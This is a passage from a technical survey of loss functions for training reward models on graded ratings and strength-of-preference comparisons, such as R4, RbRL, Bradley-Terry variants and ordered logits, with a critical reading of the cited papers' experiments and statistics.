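Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, say that this loss pulls every class towards its midpoint. At $k = 30$ this is nearly right for the three inner classes but wrong for the end classes, and at $k = 1$ it is right only for the middle class. Their gradient formula matches the one above once the term that cancels is removed. The table shows the direction of the pull rather than the final arrangement, because the boundaries move whenever the predictions do.

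Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a value of $k$ near 1 after tests with simulated ratings. They also tried a second formula for the class probabilities, based on the squared distance from the midpoint. The squared term cancels in this formula too, and at $k = 0.1$ the two formulas never differ by more than about 2.5% in any class probability. Yet the final rewards with two classes on Cheetah, a simulated running robot, were 444 and 354, with stated errors of 29 and 22. Such a large difference between nearly identical losses suggests that the runs vary a lot, so the evidence for $k = 1$ is weak.

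White and colleagues compared RbRL with learning from pairwise comparisons. With simulated feedback, ratings in five or six classes did better than comparisons on a two-legged walker. On a four-legged robot, ratings did better with two or three classes and got worse with more. In a test with human feedback, one of the researchers rated Cheetah clips, and three to seven classes worked better than two or eight.

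Their study with 20 other people allowed only two classes, good and bad, so it provides little evidence about graded ratings. Participants gave 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, but each comparison covers two clips, so they judged more clips per minute when comparing. Robots trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better.

### Adding a regression loss

Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, add squared error to the RbRL loss. The squared error compares the sum $G$, before rescaling, with a target computed from the rating $y$. For a clip of $T$ steps, the target is

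$$\log(1 + \alpha T y)$$

With 50 steps and the $\alpha$ of 0.5 that Wu and colleagues use, ratings of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 3.26, 3.93, 4.33 and 4.62. The gap between ratings 0 and 1 is therefore more than ten times the gap between 3 and 4. They chose the logarithm to keep training stable, not to match how raters see the grades, but it still determines the spacing.

They combine the two losses with weights that the model learns:

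$$L = \frac{L_{\text{class}}}{2\lambda_1^2} + \log\lambda_1 + \frac{L_{\text{reg}}}{2\lambda_2^2} + \log\lambda_2$$

For a given value of each loss, the best $\lambda^2$ equals that loss. A classification loss of 1.2 then gets a weight of 0.42, and a regression loss of 0.3 gets 1.67. Substituting the best $\lambda^2$ back into the total leaves half the logarithm of each loss plus a constant, so halving either loss lowers the total by the same amount.

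In RbRL, cross-entropy takes the order of the grades into account because all the probabilities come from one number. In the five-class example with $k = 30$, the slope for a clip at 0.1 is −9 if the rater put it in the second class and −45 if the rater put it in the top class. Wu and colleagues justify the regression term by saying that cross-entropy ignores the order of the grades, but that is true of cross-entropy with a free probability for each grade, not of RbRL.

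The regression term may help for other reasons. Wu and colleagues tested the methods on six simulated control tasks, each with two to six classes, 2,000 simulated ratings and ten runs. The combined loss consistently beat RbRL. It also beat the variants with fixed weights or only one of the two losses, apart from small reversals on two tasks. With a suitable number of classes, it beat training on the task's true reward, but this comparison favors the combined loss because its best result from five settings, selected after the fact, is compared with a single baseline.

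### R4 and ranked sums

Kharyal and colleagues remove the boundaries altogether. Their method, R4, draws one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by predicted sum, and applies squared error to the difference between rank and rating:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} (\hat{R}_i - c_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the rating, from 0 to $n-1$, and $\hat{R}_i$ the rank, with 0 for the lowest sum. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next and have no useful slope, so R4 uses the soft ranks of *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (2020). That method divides the sums by a smoothing strength and finds the closest point among all weighted averages of the possible rankings.

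Take three clips and a smoothing strength of 1, the value used in the experiments:

| Rating | Predicted sum | Ordinary rank | Soft rank | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.7 | +0.47 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.47 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first two clips are in the wrong order, so training lowers one sum and raises the other by the same amount. But if the first clip had a sum of 2.8, all neighbouring sums would be more than 1 apart. The soft ranks would then equal the ordinary ranks, so the slope would be zero and R4 would make no correction, even though the order is still wrong. Squared error on the sum or an ordered logit would correct it strongly. Each update averages 64 draws, and other clips will often move the shared weights. Kharyal and colleagues also penalise large predicted rewards, which probably helps by keeping the sums close together.

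### What the guarantee covers

Kharyal and colleagues prove that R4's solutions are "complete and minimal", meaning that a reward model minimises the loss if and only if it correctly orders every pair of clips with different ratings. If the order is correct, every rank equals its rating and the loss is zero. Conversely, if the loss is zero for every possible draw, every rank equals its rating, so the order is correct.

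The theorem makes three assumptions. The rater has a fixed reward function and assigns classes by its sum without error, the model is able to represent that function, and the ranking method returns exact ranks. The third assumption sits badly with gradient descent, since exact ranks have no slope. A second theorem allows each rank to be off by a small amount $\epsilon$, and counts any model with a loss of at most $\epsilon^2$ as a solution, provided that

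$$\epsilon < \frac{\sqrt{2n} - 2}{n - 2}$$

For five classes, the limit is 0.39. Two clips with equal sums get soft ranks that are each off by 0.5. This error exceeds the limit for any number of classes, so this theorem doesn't cover near ties either.

Neither theorem guarantees that training will find a solution or that all solutions are equally useful. In the walking example, rewards of 1 for walking and −1 for falling order the two clips correctly, and so do rewards of 1 and 0.9. A robot trained on the second pair gets little extra reward for staying upright. The same guarantee would hold for any loss that reaches its minimum exactly when the order is right.

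### Tests of R4

In the first set of tests, Kharyal and colleagues simulated ratings by dividing the task's true reward into four or six classes. They trained reward models on a fixed set of clips with R4 or RbRL, then trained five robots on each.

| Task | R4 | RbRL | $p$, final reward | $p$, whole learning curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.311 | 0.002 |
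| Half Cheetah | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 | 0.015 |

R4 did better on average in all three tasks. The paper claims $p < 0.03$ on at least one of the two measures in each task, but its figures for Reacher contradict this. Another test on the pendulum moved some ratings up or down by one class. R4 did about as well with 80% of the ratings altered as RbRL did with 10% altered.

The second set collected simulated feedback while the robot was learning. It added PEBBLE, SURF and QPA, three methods that learn from comparisons. The table gives the mean final reward over five runs.

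| Task | R4 | RbRL | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 737 | 77 | 627 (QPA) |
| Walker-stand | 594 | 239 | 293 (SURF) |
| Cheetah-run | 748 | 111 | 502 (QPA) |
| Quadruped-walk | 501 | 438 | 142 (SURF) |
| Quadruped-run | 451 | 467 | 215 (PEBBLE) |
| Humanoid-stand | 537 | 5 | 30 (PEBBLE) |

Some of these gaps are too large to be due to chance, but the paper's statistics overstate the significance of the rest. It reports $p = 0.005$ for R4 against QPA on Walker-walk, but the stated spreads and five runs per method would give about 0.4. The reported value is consistent with about 50 data points per method, so the test seems to have treated episodes from the same run as independent. The paper also reports that R4 learned significantly faster than every other method in three tasks, but by the paper's measure of the whole learning curve, this is true only for Humanoid-stand.

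These tests also vary more than the loss. R4 collected more feedback early in training, chose clips differently and changed its classes during training, on some tasks from 17 narrow classes to 10 broader ones. Kharyal and colleagues checked the first two changes, and R4 did about as well without them in two of three tasks. The tests on fixed clips isolate the effect of the loss better.

Consistent with the earlier point about order, R4's reward model on Cheetah-run matched the true reward's ranking of clips much less closely than PEBBLE's did (0.60 against 0.88, where 1 is perfect). Yet the robot trained with R4 scored 748, against 464 with PEBBLE. Each model ranked clips from its own training, so the two agreement figures are not strictly comparable.

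Finally, eight people rated clips of Reacher, Hopper (a one-legged robot) or both, and chose how many classes to use, which ranged from 4 to 12. From 100 ratings per person and task, R4 reached −27.7 on Reacher against −44.6 for RbRL, and 1,410 on Hopper against 724, both with $p$ below 0.006. This is the best evidence for R4, since human ratings don't follow a formula. However, participants had help from instructions that described which behaviours were better than others, and they could skip clips they were unsure about.

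Some participants put only one clip in a class. R4 draws from every class each time, so that clip appears in every draw, while a clip in a class of 40 appears in one draw in 40. A single careless rating at the end of the scale could therefore have a large influence.

The Hopper clips also varied in length, up to 200 steps, and were shorter when the robot fell early. A model that gave every step the same positive reward would rank many failures below the successes, so a model could get good results on Hopper without learning much about hopping.

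### Differences within a class

Kharyal and colleagues object that RbRL erases differences between clips with the same rating. White and colleagues concede this and suggest refining the reward with comparisons afterwards. The objection still holds after the correction about midpoints, because RbRL still pulls the clips in a class towards a single point. The problem may be even worse for the end classes, since RbRL pulls all the best clips towards 1.

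It applies to the more common losses as well:

| Loss | Pull on a clip in a middle class | Pull on a clip in the top class |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Towards the grade | Towards the grade |
| RbRL | Towards one point, if $k$ is large | Towards 1 |
| Ordered logit | Towards the centre of the interval | Upwards, ever more weakly |
| R4 | None, once the sums are in order and far enough apart | None, under the same condition |

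Plain squared error has this problem most, because it sets a single target score for each class. The ordered logit has it only in the middle classes, where the pull is weak. With thresholds at −1 and 1, a clip rated in the middle class with a score of 0.8 gets a slope of only 0.31. PRank makes no correction when the score is inside the right interval, so, like R4, it avoids the problem.

But R4 doesn't learn the differences within a class either. It leaves them unconstrained, so any order there comes from how the network generalises. Noisy ratings weaken the objection further. If raters give similar clips sometimes a 4 and sometimes a 5, squared error moves the scores of those clips towards their average, perhaps 4.4, which is above the score of a clip that everyone rates 4. The objection is strongest when ratings have no noise and the network can fit them exactly, but a small network that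 has to produce each sum from separate step rewards can rarely give every clip in a class the same sum.

A developer who needs finer distinctions can add information that the ratings lack. *RoboDemo* (2026), a system for robot manipulation, trains a single score on both five-grade ratings, using learned thresholds, and pairwise comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model.

### Simulated raters and small networks

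Most of these results come from simulated raters that assign classes by true reward without error. R4's first theorem assumes such raters, so the tests favour R4. Moving some ratings by one class at random simulates only mild inconsistency, whereas people in the R4 study often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards.

Simulated labels don't always overstate a method's performance, though. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected labels from about 100 crowd workers and compared them with simulated ones. In three driving tasks, the average success rate was 71% with human labels and 63% with simulated ones. For one algorithm on walking and running robots, however, the average score was 51.9 with human labels and 74.8 with simulated ones. They made this comparison at scale only for pairwise choices, so it doesn't show how human and simulated grades would differ.

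R4's reward models had one hidden layer with 10 or 100 units. A language model with billions of parameters could fit noisy ratings far more closely, which might strengthen the pull within classes and make R4's confident mistakes more common. Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 against only one other loss for ratings, RbRL. They did not compare it with plain squared error or an ordered logit on the same clips, so a developer choosing between R4 and these standard losses would have to run that comparison first.

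## Using comparisons that say how much better

A rater who compares two responses can report which one is better and how strongly she prefers it. The standard loss for pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss, ignores the strength of the preference. Developers can add this information in several ways, most of which change a single term in the loss.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives every response a positive worth, $e^s$, and sets its chance of winning equal to its share of the pair's total worth:

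$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Let $d$ be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The loss and its slope are then

$$L = -\log\sigma(d), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial d} = -\frac{\sigma(d)\,(1-\sigma(d))}{\sigma(d)} = -(1-\sigma(d))$$

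Training pushes the two scores apart with equal force, and the update for the linear layer is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,(h_c - h_r)$$

where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the inputs for the chosen and rejected responses. This is the delta rule with a probability in place of the score: the target is 1 and the prediction is $\sigma(d)$. A pair with a difference of 1 gets a correction of 0.27, and a pair that the model has badly wrong, with a difference of −3, gets 0.95. The constant $b$ never moves, because it cancels out of the difference.

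If 80% of raters prefer one response, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. If 99% do, it is lowest at a difference of 4.60. If everyone agrees, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so the scores keep spreading, much as they can under the ordered logit. The model therefore learns distances only from how often raters disagree. If everyone in the wine example prefers D to both C and A, these comparisons don't lead plain Bradley-Terry to score A, the bleach, further below D than C is. A label such as "much better" adds information about the size of the gap.

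### Four ways to use "much better"

Meta put a margin inside the loss for Llama 2. *Beyond Binary Preferences* gives the margins as 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) moved the margin outside the logarithm, where it weights the loss, and called the result Scaled Bradley-Terry. Other developers use a soft label, which replaces the certain win with a probability $p$, for example 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for the same four grades.

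$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(d-m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(d)$$

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

The fourth way applies the ordered logit to the difference $d$ instead of a single score. If the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 means "about equal", one from 0.5 to 1.5 means "slightly better", and one above 3 means "much better".

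The table shows all four for a pair with a score difference of 1 and the strongest label ($m = 3$, $p = 0.95$). The last column shows the slope for a pair that the model has scored too far apart, with a difference of 3 and the label "slightly better" ($m = 1$, $p = 0.75$).

| | Loss, "much better" at 1 | Slope | Slope, "slightly better" at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.31 | −0.27 | −0.05 |
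| Margin | 2.13 | −0.88 | −0.12 |
| Scaled | 0.94 | −0.81 | −0.05 |
| Soft label | 0.36 | −0.22 | +0.20 |
| Learned thresholds | 2.13 | −0.88 | +0.74 |

A negative slope widens the difference and a positive one narrows it. Only the soft label and the thresholds can narrow a difference, so only they can teach the model that one response is just slightly better.

The margin and the thresholds give the same numbers for the strongest label because they define the same loss for that label. The chance of a label above the top threshold $\theta$ is $1 - \sigma(\theta - d) = \sigma(d - \theta)$, so the top threshold is a margin that the model learns from the data. For the weaker labels, the thresholds also set an upper limit on $d$.

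A soft label of 0.95 sets a target reward difference of 2.94 for every "much better" pair. These targets can conflict when a prompt has several responses. If C is much better than B and B is much better than A, the two targets add up to a difference of 5.9 between C and A. But the strongest label a rater can give C over A is also "much better", which sets the target for that pair at 2.94. With the margin or the thresholds, the strongest label means "at least this much better", which avoids the conflict.

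The margin gives a loss of 2.13 to a pair the model already orders correctly, but the slope for that pair is negative, so training widens the correct difference and never reverses it. Wang and colleagues' concern that this high loss could drive the model away from correct predictions therefore does not hold. A better objection is that the margin still has a steep slope on pairs that need little correction. At a difference of 3 with the strongest label, its slope is −0.50, against −0.14 for the scaled loss. At −3, where the model is confidently wrong, the slopes are −1.00 and −2.86, so the scaled loss corrects serious mistakes most strongly. Wang and colleagues add that raters err more often on slight preferences, which the scaled loss weights least.

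Weighting changes the best score difference only when raters disagree, though. If every rater agrees, a "slightly better" pair and a "much better" pair both have their lowest loss at an infinite difference, and the larger weight only makes the difference grow faster during training. If four raters find A slightly better and one finds B much better, the total weights are 4 and 3, and weighting lowers the best difference from 1.39 to 0.29.

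According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Meta asked for four grades of preference for Llama 3, but merged the top two and discarded all other pairs. With only one grade left, a margin that depends on the grade becomes a constant and carries no information about preference strength.

### What a soft label should mean

The usual soft labels are guesses. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the average label across raters should equal the share of people who would prefer the first response. They suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree.

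Under that assumption, finer labels contain less noise. If 80% of people prefer response A, a binary label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. If raters can also declare a tie, worth 0.5, the label could be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, which gives the same average but a variance of 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a better guarantee about performance on new data, though not necessarily better performance.

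The strength of a preference doesn't determine the share of people who hold it. If everyone agrees that D is slightly better than C, the share is 100% and the label should be 1, not 0.75. A rater who follows the new guideline has to predict other people's choices, which is a different task from judging how much better one answer is than another.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on 80,000 pairs from a public dataset. They used a reward model with 27 billion parameters to get preference probabilities, then drew coarser and finer labels from those probabilities. They trained two small language models as reward models, five times each. The table gives mean accuracy on RewardBench.

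| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Moving from two levels to three brings most of the gain. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the differences were all below one point. The simulated raters were built to satisfy the assumption, and finer labels also transferred more of the large model's knowledge to the small one. Liu and colleagues compare this to knowledge distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. The experiment is good evidence that soft labels work when they are accurate, but people's labels may not be accurate.

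A second experiment replaced some of the pairs with ties and kept the total at 32,768. RewardBench accuracy showed no clear trend: for Gemma it was 83.2% with no ties, 84.9% with a quarter, 82.8% with half and 82.4% with three quarters. But ties brought Gemma's probabilities much closer to the large model's, with cross-entropy falling from 6.48 with no ties to 0.60 with a quarter. Assigning 50% to every pair would give 0.69, so without ties Gemma's probabilities were much worse than that. Training on a tie pulls the two scores together, which stops the differences from growing without limit. This is a good reason to keep tied pairs even if the ranking doesn't improve. Training on ties alone fails because giving everything the same score then minimises the loss.

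### The same responses, rated and compared

Comparisons between losses are hard to interpret if the ratings and the preferences come from different responses. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the HelpSteer2 responses, which raters had both rated and compared. After rating both responses to a prompt, each rater marked one as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie.

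As with the ratings, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preferences, this time rounding to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these three were far apart and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs. Because raters could not choose a tie, a zero usually means they disagreed about which response was better (for example, two slightly preferred one response and the third slightly preferred the other), not that they found the responses equal. The filtering raised agreement from a kappa of 0.489 to 0.878.

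Preference strength has a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Yet in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the raters still consistently preferred one response. Some of these preferences reflect real differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to record. But the guidelines also told raters to prefer the shorter answer when two seemed otherwise equal, so some of the consistency may come from that rule.

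Wang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with each loss:

| | RewardBench | Chat-Hard part |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Plain, started from helpfulness regression | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Margin, started from helpfulness regression | 93.0 | 83.8 |
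| Scaled, started from helpfulness regression | 93.7 | 85.7 |

Squared error on a single rating did about as well as the best loss on comparisons, and combining the two did slightly better than either. The scaled loss beat the plain loss by 3.2 points on Chat-Hard, where preference strength ought to matter most because the pairs contain a good answer and a great one. The margin loss did worse than the plain loss. Wang and colleagues raised the final score to 94.1 by moving the weights further in the direction from the regression model to the scaled one, about one and a half times the original distance.

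I would be wrong to read much into the smaller gaps.

Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates for each loss and up to four checkpoints per run, and reported the checkpoint with the highest RewardBench score, so they used the same benchmark to select the models and to rank them. When they removed 42 prompts that overlapped with RewardBench, the best result fell from 93.7 to 93.3. That 0.4-point drop is more than half the gap between the combination and plain regression. The training data were also not perfectly matched. They trained the regression model for two passes over about 20,000 rated responses, but trained the Bradley-Terry models for only one pass over 6,766 pairs because a second pass led to overfitting.

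### Learned thresholds against fixed numbers

HelpSteer2-Preference did not include learned thresholds. *Beyond Binary Preferences* compares them with the margin, the scaled loss and soft labels on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Zephyr). Combining the three models with two training datasets (the preferences from HelpSteer2 and from its successor, HelpSteer3) and two benchmarks gives twelve settings.

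Three versions use thresholds. The first is an ordered logit with symmetric thresholds, so "A is much better than B" and "B is much better than A" lie equally far from zero. The second is an ordered logit that learns each threshold freely, and the third uses the all-threshold loss. The table gives each method's accuracy, averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset, and the number of settings in which it had the best overall score.

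| | RM-Bench | RewardBench | Settings won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 62.8% | 75.4% | 1 |
| Scaled | 62.0% | 76.8% | 2 |
| Soft label | 59.9% | 73.8% | 1 |
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 63.8% | 78.5% | 7 |
| Ordered logit, free | 60.1% | 75.1% | 0 |
| All-threshold | 60.7% | 75.3% | 1 |

Methods with learned thresholds won 8 of the 12 settings, including 5 of 6 on RM-Bench but only 3 of 6 on RewardBench. Half the methods use learned thresholds, so they would win about 6 settings by chance. The abstract's phrase "consistently achieves competitive or superior performance" fits the symmetric version reasonably well, but not the other two, which did no better than the margin loss or the scaled loss.

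As printed, the formula for the all-threshold loss gives "about equal" and "slightly better" the same loss when the first response is the better one. If the code follows the formula, the model cannot learn to tell these labels apart, which may explain why this loss performed poorly.

Each result comes from a single run. The search for good settings included the penalty on the thresholds, whose value varied by model and dataset, but the paper describes no similar search over margins, weights or soft labels. The baselines also don't include squared error on single ratings, although HelpSteer2 has those ratings and Wang and colleagues had found that regression worked as well as the scaled loss.

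### Error size, noise and predicted strength

The paper also reports three tests that measure more than the ranking, and each needs careful interpretation. The first compares the symmetric ordered logit with plain Bradley-Terry on RewardBench. The number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 433 to 282, and the average size of an error, meaning how far the worse response scored above the better one, fell from 3.83 to 0.50.

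Much of that second fall is probably due to a change in the scale of the scores. The ordered logit included a penalty that keeps scores small, while the Bradley-Terry scores were unconstrained. The largest error was about 20 under Bradley-Terry and 2.5 under the ordered logit, a ratio of 8, and the average errors have a ratio of 7.6. Dividing every Bradley-Terry score by 8 would produce nearly the same figures without changing any rankings. Dividing each model's errors by the typical difference between its scores would give a better comparison of how serious they are.

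The second test adds noise to the labels. Moving every label up or down one level at random hardly affected the symmetric ordered logit, which scored 84.6% on RewardBench against 84.3% with clean labels. The small effect is not very surprising, because a shift of one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but can never reverse it, and RewardBench tests only the direction of the preference. The paper calls this noise systematic, but the shifts go in random directions, whereas a strict or lenient rater would shift labels in one direction. Replacing labels with random ones lowered accuracy more, to 80.4% with a quarter replaced, 75.7% with half and 53.2% with all. The paper tested no other loss this way, so it is unclear whether the thresholds explain the symmetric ordered logit's tolerance of noise.

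The noise test also gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. Accuracy was 80.8% with three quarters of the labels shifted, lower than with all of them shifted. More noise should not raise accuracy, so differences of three or four points can apparently arise by chance, and many of the gaps between methods are smaller than that.

The last test measures how well a model predicts the strength of a preference. For the three older losses, the researchers trained the reward model first, froze it and then fitted thresholds to its score differences. The table shows results on 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2. The bottom row is calculated from each label's share of the whole dataset.

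| | Exact label | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled, thresholds fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Margin, thresholds fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft label, thresholds fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Symmetric ordered logit | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| Always answering "about equal" | about 22% | about 55% |

Thresholds fitted afterwards did worse than giving the same answer every time, probably because the researchers fitted them on pairs that the reward model had already seen five times. A model separates the scores of familiar pairs more widely than those of new ones, so thresholds fitted on familiar pairs are wrong for new pairs. This is a reason not to fit thresholds on training data, but it doesn't show that a developer has to learn them together with the scores. Fitting them on held-out pairs would be a fairer test.

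The paper also reports about 55% exact accuracy and 85% accuracy within one level on HelpSteer3 validation data, and its introduction quotes the 85%. The test figures of 29.7% and 72.5% are for HelpSteer2, so the gap partly reflects the different datasets. On the HelpSteer2 training pairs, the same method reached 60.2% and 95.7%, which suggests substantial overfitting. A developer who wants to use predicted strengths should expect accuracy closer to the test figures on a dataset the size of HelpSteer2.

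### What is lost when ratings become pairs

Many developers have only single ratings and turn them into pairs to use one of these losses. Most obviously, this discards the common level across prompts, which a fixed cut-off needs. Wang and colleagues' best model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the chosen one as the rejected one.

Using the difference between ratings as the margin or weight keeps some information about how strong the preference is, but it again assumes that the steps between ratings are equal. Equal ratings yield no winner, and the 45.5% figure suggests that raters would have picked a winner in nearly half of those pairs if they had compared the responses directly.

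Converting ratings into pairs also spreads one rating's error across several pairs. Four rated responses to a prompt give six pairs, but only four independent judgements. If a careless rater gives response D a 2 instead of a 5, two of D's three pairs (against B with a 3 and C with a 4) now have the wrong winner. The difference between two ratings is also noisier than either rating. If each rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.7, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.0. But a rater's general strictness cancels out if the same person rated both responses.

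Wang and colleagues compared converted ratings with direct comparisons in two tests. In the first, they started from the helpfulness regression model, which scored 93.0, and trained it with the scaled loss. It reached 93.7 with direct comparisons and 92.9 with converted ratings, but the model had already been trained on those ratings, so the converted pairs added no new information. The second test used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy itself and needs no reward model. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user questions judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the policy won 52.8% of comparisons after training on direct preferences and 47.7% after training on converted ratings. On AlpacaEval, the figures were 40.4% and 32.6%. The second test is more convincing, although the starting model scored higher on Arena Hard (55.7%) than either trained policy.

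### Training on ratings and comparisons together

A developer who has both ratings and comparisons can train on each without converting either. Wang and colleagues trained on the ratings first and the comparisons second. The reverse order, starting regression from a Bradley-Terry model, scored lower, at 92.2. They attribute this to the scale of the Bradley-Terry model's scores, which run from about −35 to 5 and so produce very large squared errors when regression on ratings from 0 to 4 begins.

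The other option is to train on both at once. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, attach two linear layers to one language model. The first produces a single score for the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second predicts the ratings for several attributes. The total loss is the sum

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(w_S \cdot (h_c - h_r)\big) + \lVert W_M h - y \rVert^2$$

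where $w_S$ holds the weights of the first layer, $W_M$ those of the second, and $y$ the list of attribute ratings. The two terms can use different prompts and responses. Both send gradients into the shared network, so the ratings shape the inputs from which the first layer computes its score, and the comparisons do the same for the second layer.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to reduce reward hacking on prompts unlike the training data. They trained a reward model with 2 billion parameters jointly on a public set of preferences and the HelpSteer2 ratings, then used it for policy optimisation and for best-of-n with up to 405 responses per prompt. A separate reward model with 7 billion parameters judged the results, so the test measures agreement with a larger model, not with people. Joint training scored highest in both uses. Training two separate models and averaging their scores did less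 well, and in best-of-n it did worse than a plain Bradley-Terry model, apparently because the model trained on the small set of ratings was weak.

The score from the first layer alone worked about as well as an average of both layers. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a theorem that the average attribute score is at least $c\,s - \varepsilon$, where $s$ is the Bradley-Terry score and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. A high Bradley-Terry score guarantees decent attribute ratings only if $\varepsilon$ is small. The theorem assumes bounded inputs, and with bounded inputs and finite weights, some $\varepsilon$ always satisfies the inequality, even for unrelated scores. A simpler possible explanation is that Bradley-Terry scores can spread over a much wider range than ratings, in which case they dominate any plain average of the two.

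Joint training has a practical advantage over the two-stage method because the finished model still has a layer that predicts ratings. Running the network once gives a developer both a Bradley-Terry score for choosing between responses to the same prompt and a predicted rating for discarding poor responses across different prompts.

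## What squashing the output does during training

A linear layer that predicts ratings can return 5.8 or 0.3 on a scale of 1 to 5. Some developers prevent this by giving the output a limited range before they compute the loss. For a five-point scale, they can use

- a logistic output, $1 + 4\sigma(s)$
- a tanh output, $3 + 2\tanh(s)$
- a clipped output, which is the score itself between 1 and 5 and the nearer limit otherwise
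- an expected grade, $1 + \sum_k \sigma(s - \theta_k)$, from a score and learned thresholds.

(Rating-based reinforcement learning bounds its output differently, by rescaling each batch.) All four keep predictions on the scale. They also affect how the model learns, and the size of that effect depends mostly on the loss used with them.

### Shrinking gradients

The calculation is simplest with grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a 5 becomes a target $t$ of 1. With a logistic output $p = \sigma(s)$ and squared error, the chain rule gives

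$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(p - t)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = (p - t)\,p(1-p)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the slope of the logistic function. It is 0.25 at a score of 0 and shrinks towards zero as the score moves away from 0 in either direction. Suppose a response has a grade of 5 and a score of −4. The output is 0.018, so the error is −0.98, nearly the largest possible. But $p(1-p)$ is only 0.0177, so the gradient is only −0.017. The output is said to be saturated when it is so close to its limit that changes in the score hardly move it.

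The log loss (cross-entropy), $-t\log p - (1-t)\log(1-p)$, has the gradient $p - t$, which is −0.98 here. With a single input of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the log loss takes about 50 steps to bring the score from −4 to 0, and squared error takes about 690. Starting from −8, the log loss takes about 90 steps and squared error about 30,000. Optimisers such as AdamW enlarge small gradients for each weight, not for each example, so a saturated response in a mixed batch still has little influence compared with the others.

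The other outputs have the same problem to different degrees. The table gives the gradients for a score of −4 and a target at the top of the range.

| Output | Range | Output at −4 | Gradient, squared error | Gradient, matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0 to 1 | 0.018 | −0.017 | −0.98 |
| Tanh | −1 to 1 | −0.999 | −0.0027 | −2.00 |
| Clipped | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Expected grade, thresholds −3, −1, 1, 3 | 1 to 5 | 1.32 | −0.92 | −3.68 |

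The ranges differ, so only the two gradients within a row can be compared. Tanh saturates at half the score where the logistic function does, because $\tanh(s) = 2\sigma(2s) - 1$. The expected grade saturates later because its lowest threshold is still close to the score. At a score of −8, its squared-error gradient has shrunk to −0.03.

A network can also compute an expected grade from a separate probability for each grade. Suppose it puts 98% on grade 1 and 0.5% on each of the others, and the rater gave a 5. Both squared error on the expected grade of 1.05 and cross-entropy raise the output for grade 5, but the gradient is −0.08 with squared error and −0.995 with cross-entropy.

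### Matching losses

The log loss removes the problem because its own slope contains a division by $p(1-p)$, which cancels the small factor. In 1996, Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, showed how to construct such a loss for any increasing, differentiable squashing function $\varphi$. They called it the matching loss:

$$L_\varphi = \int_{\varphi^{-1}(y)}^{s} \big(\varphi(z) - y\big)\, dz, \qquad \frac{\partial L_\varphi}{\partial s} = \varphi(s) - y$$

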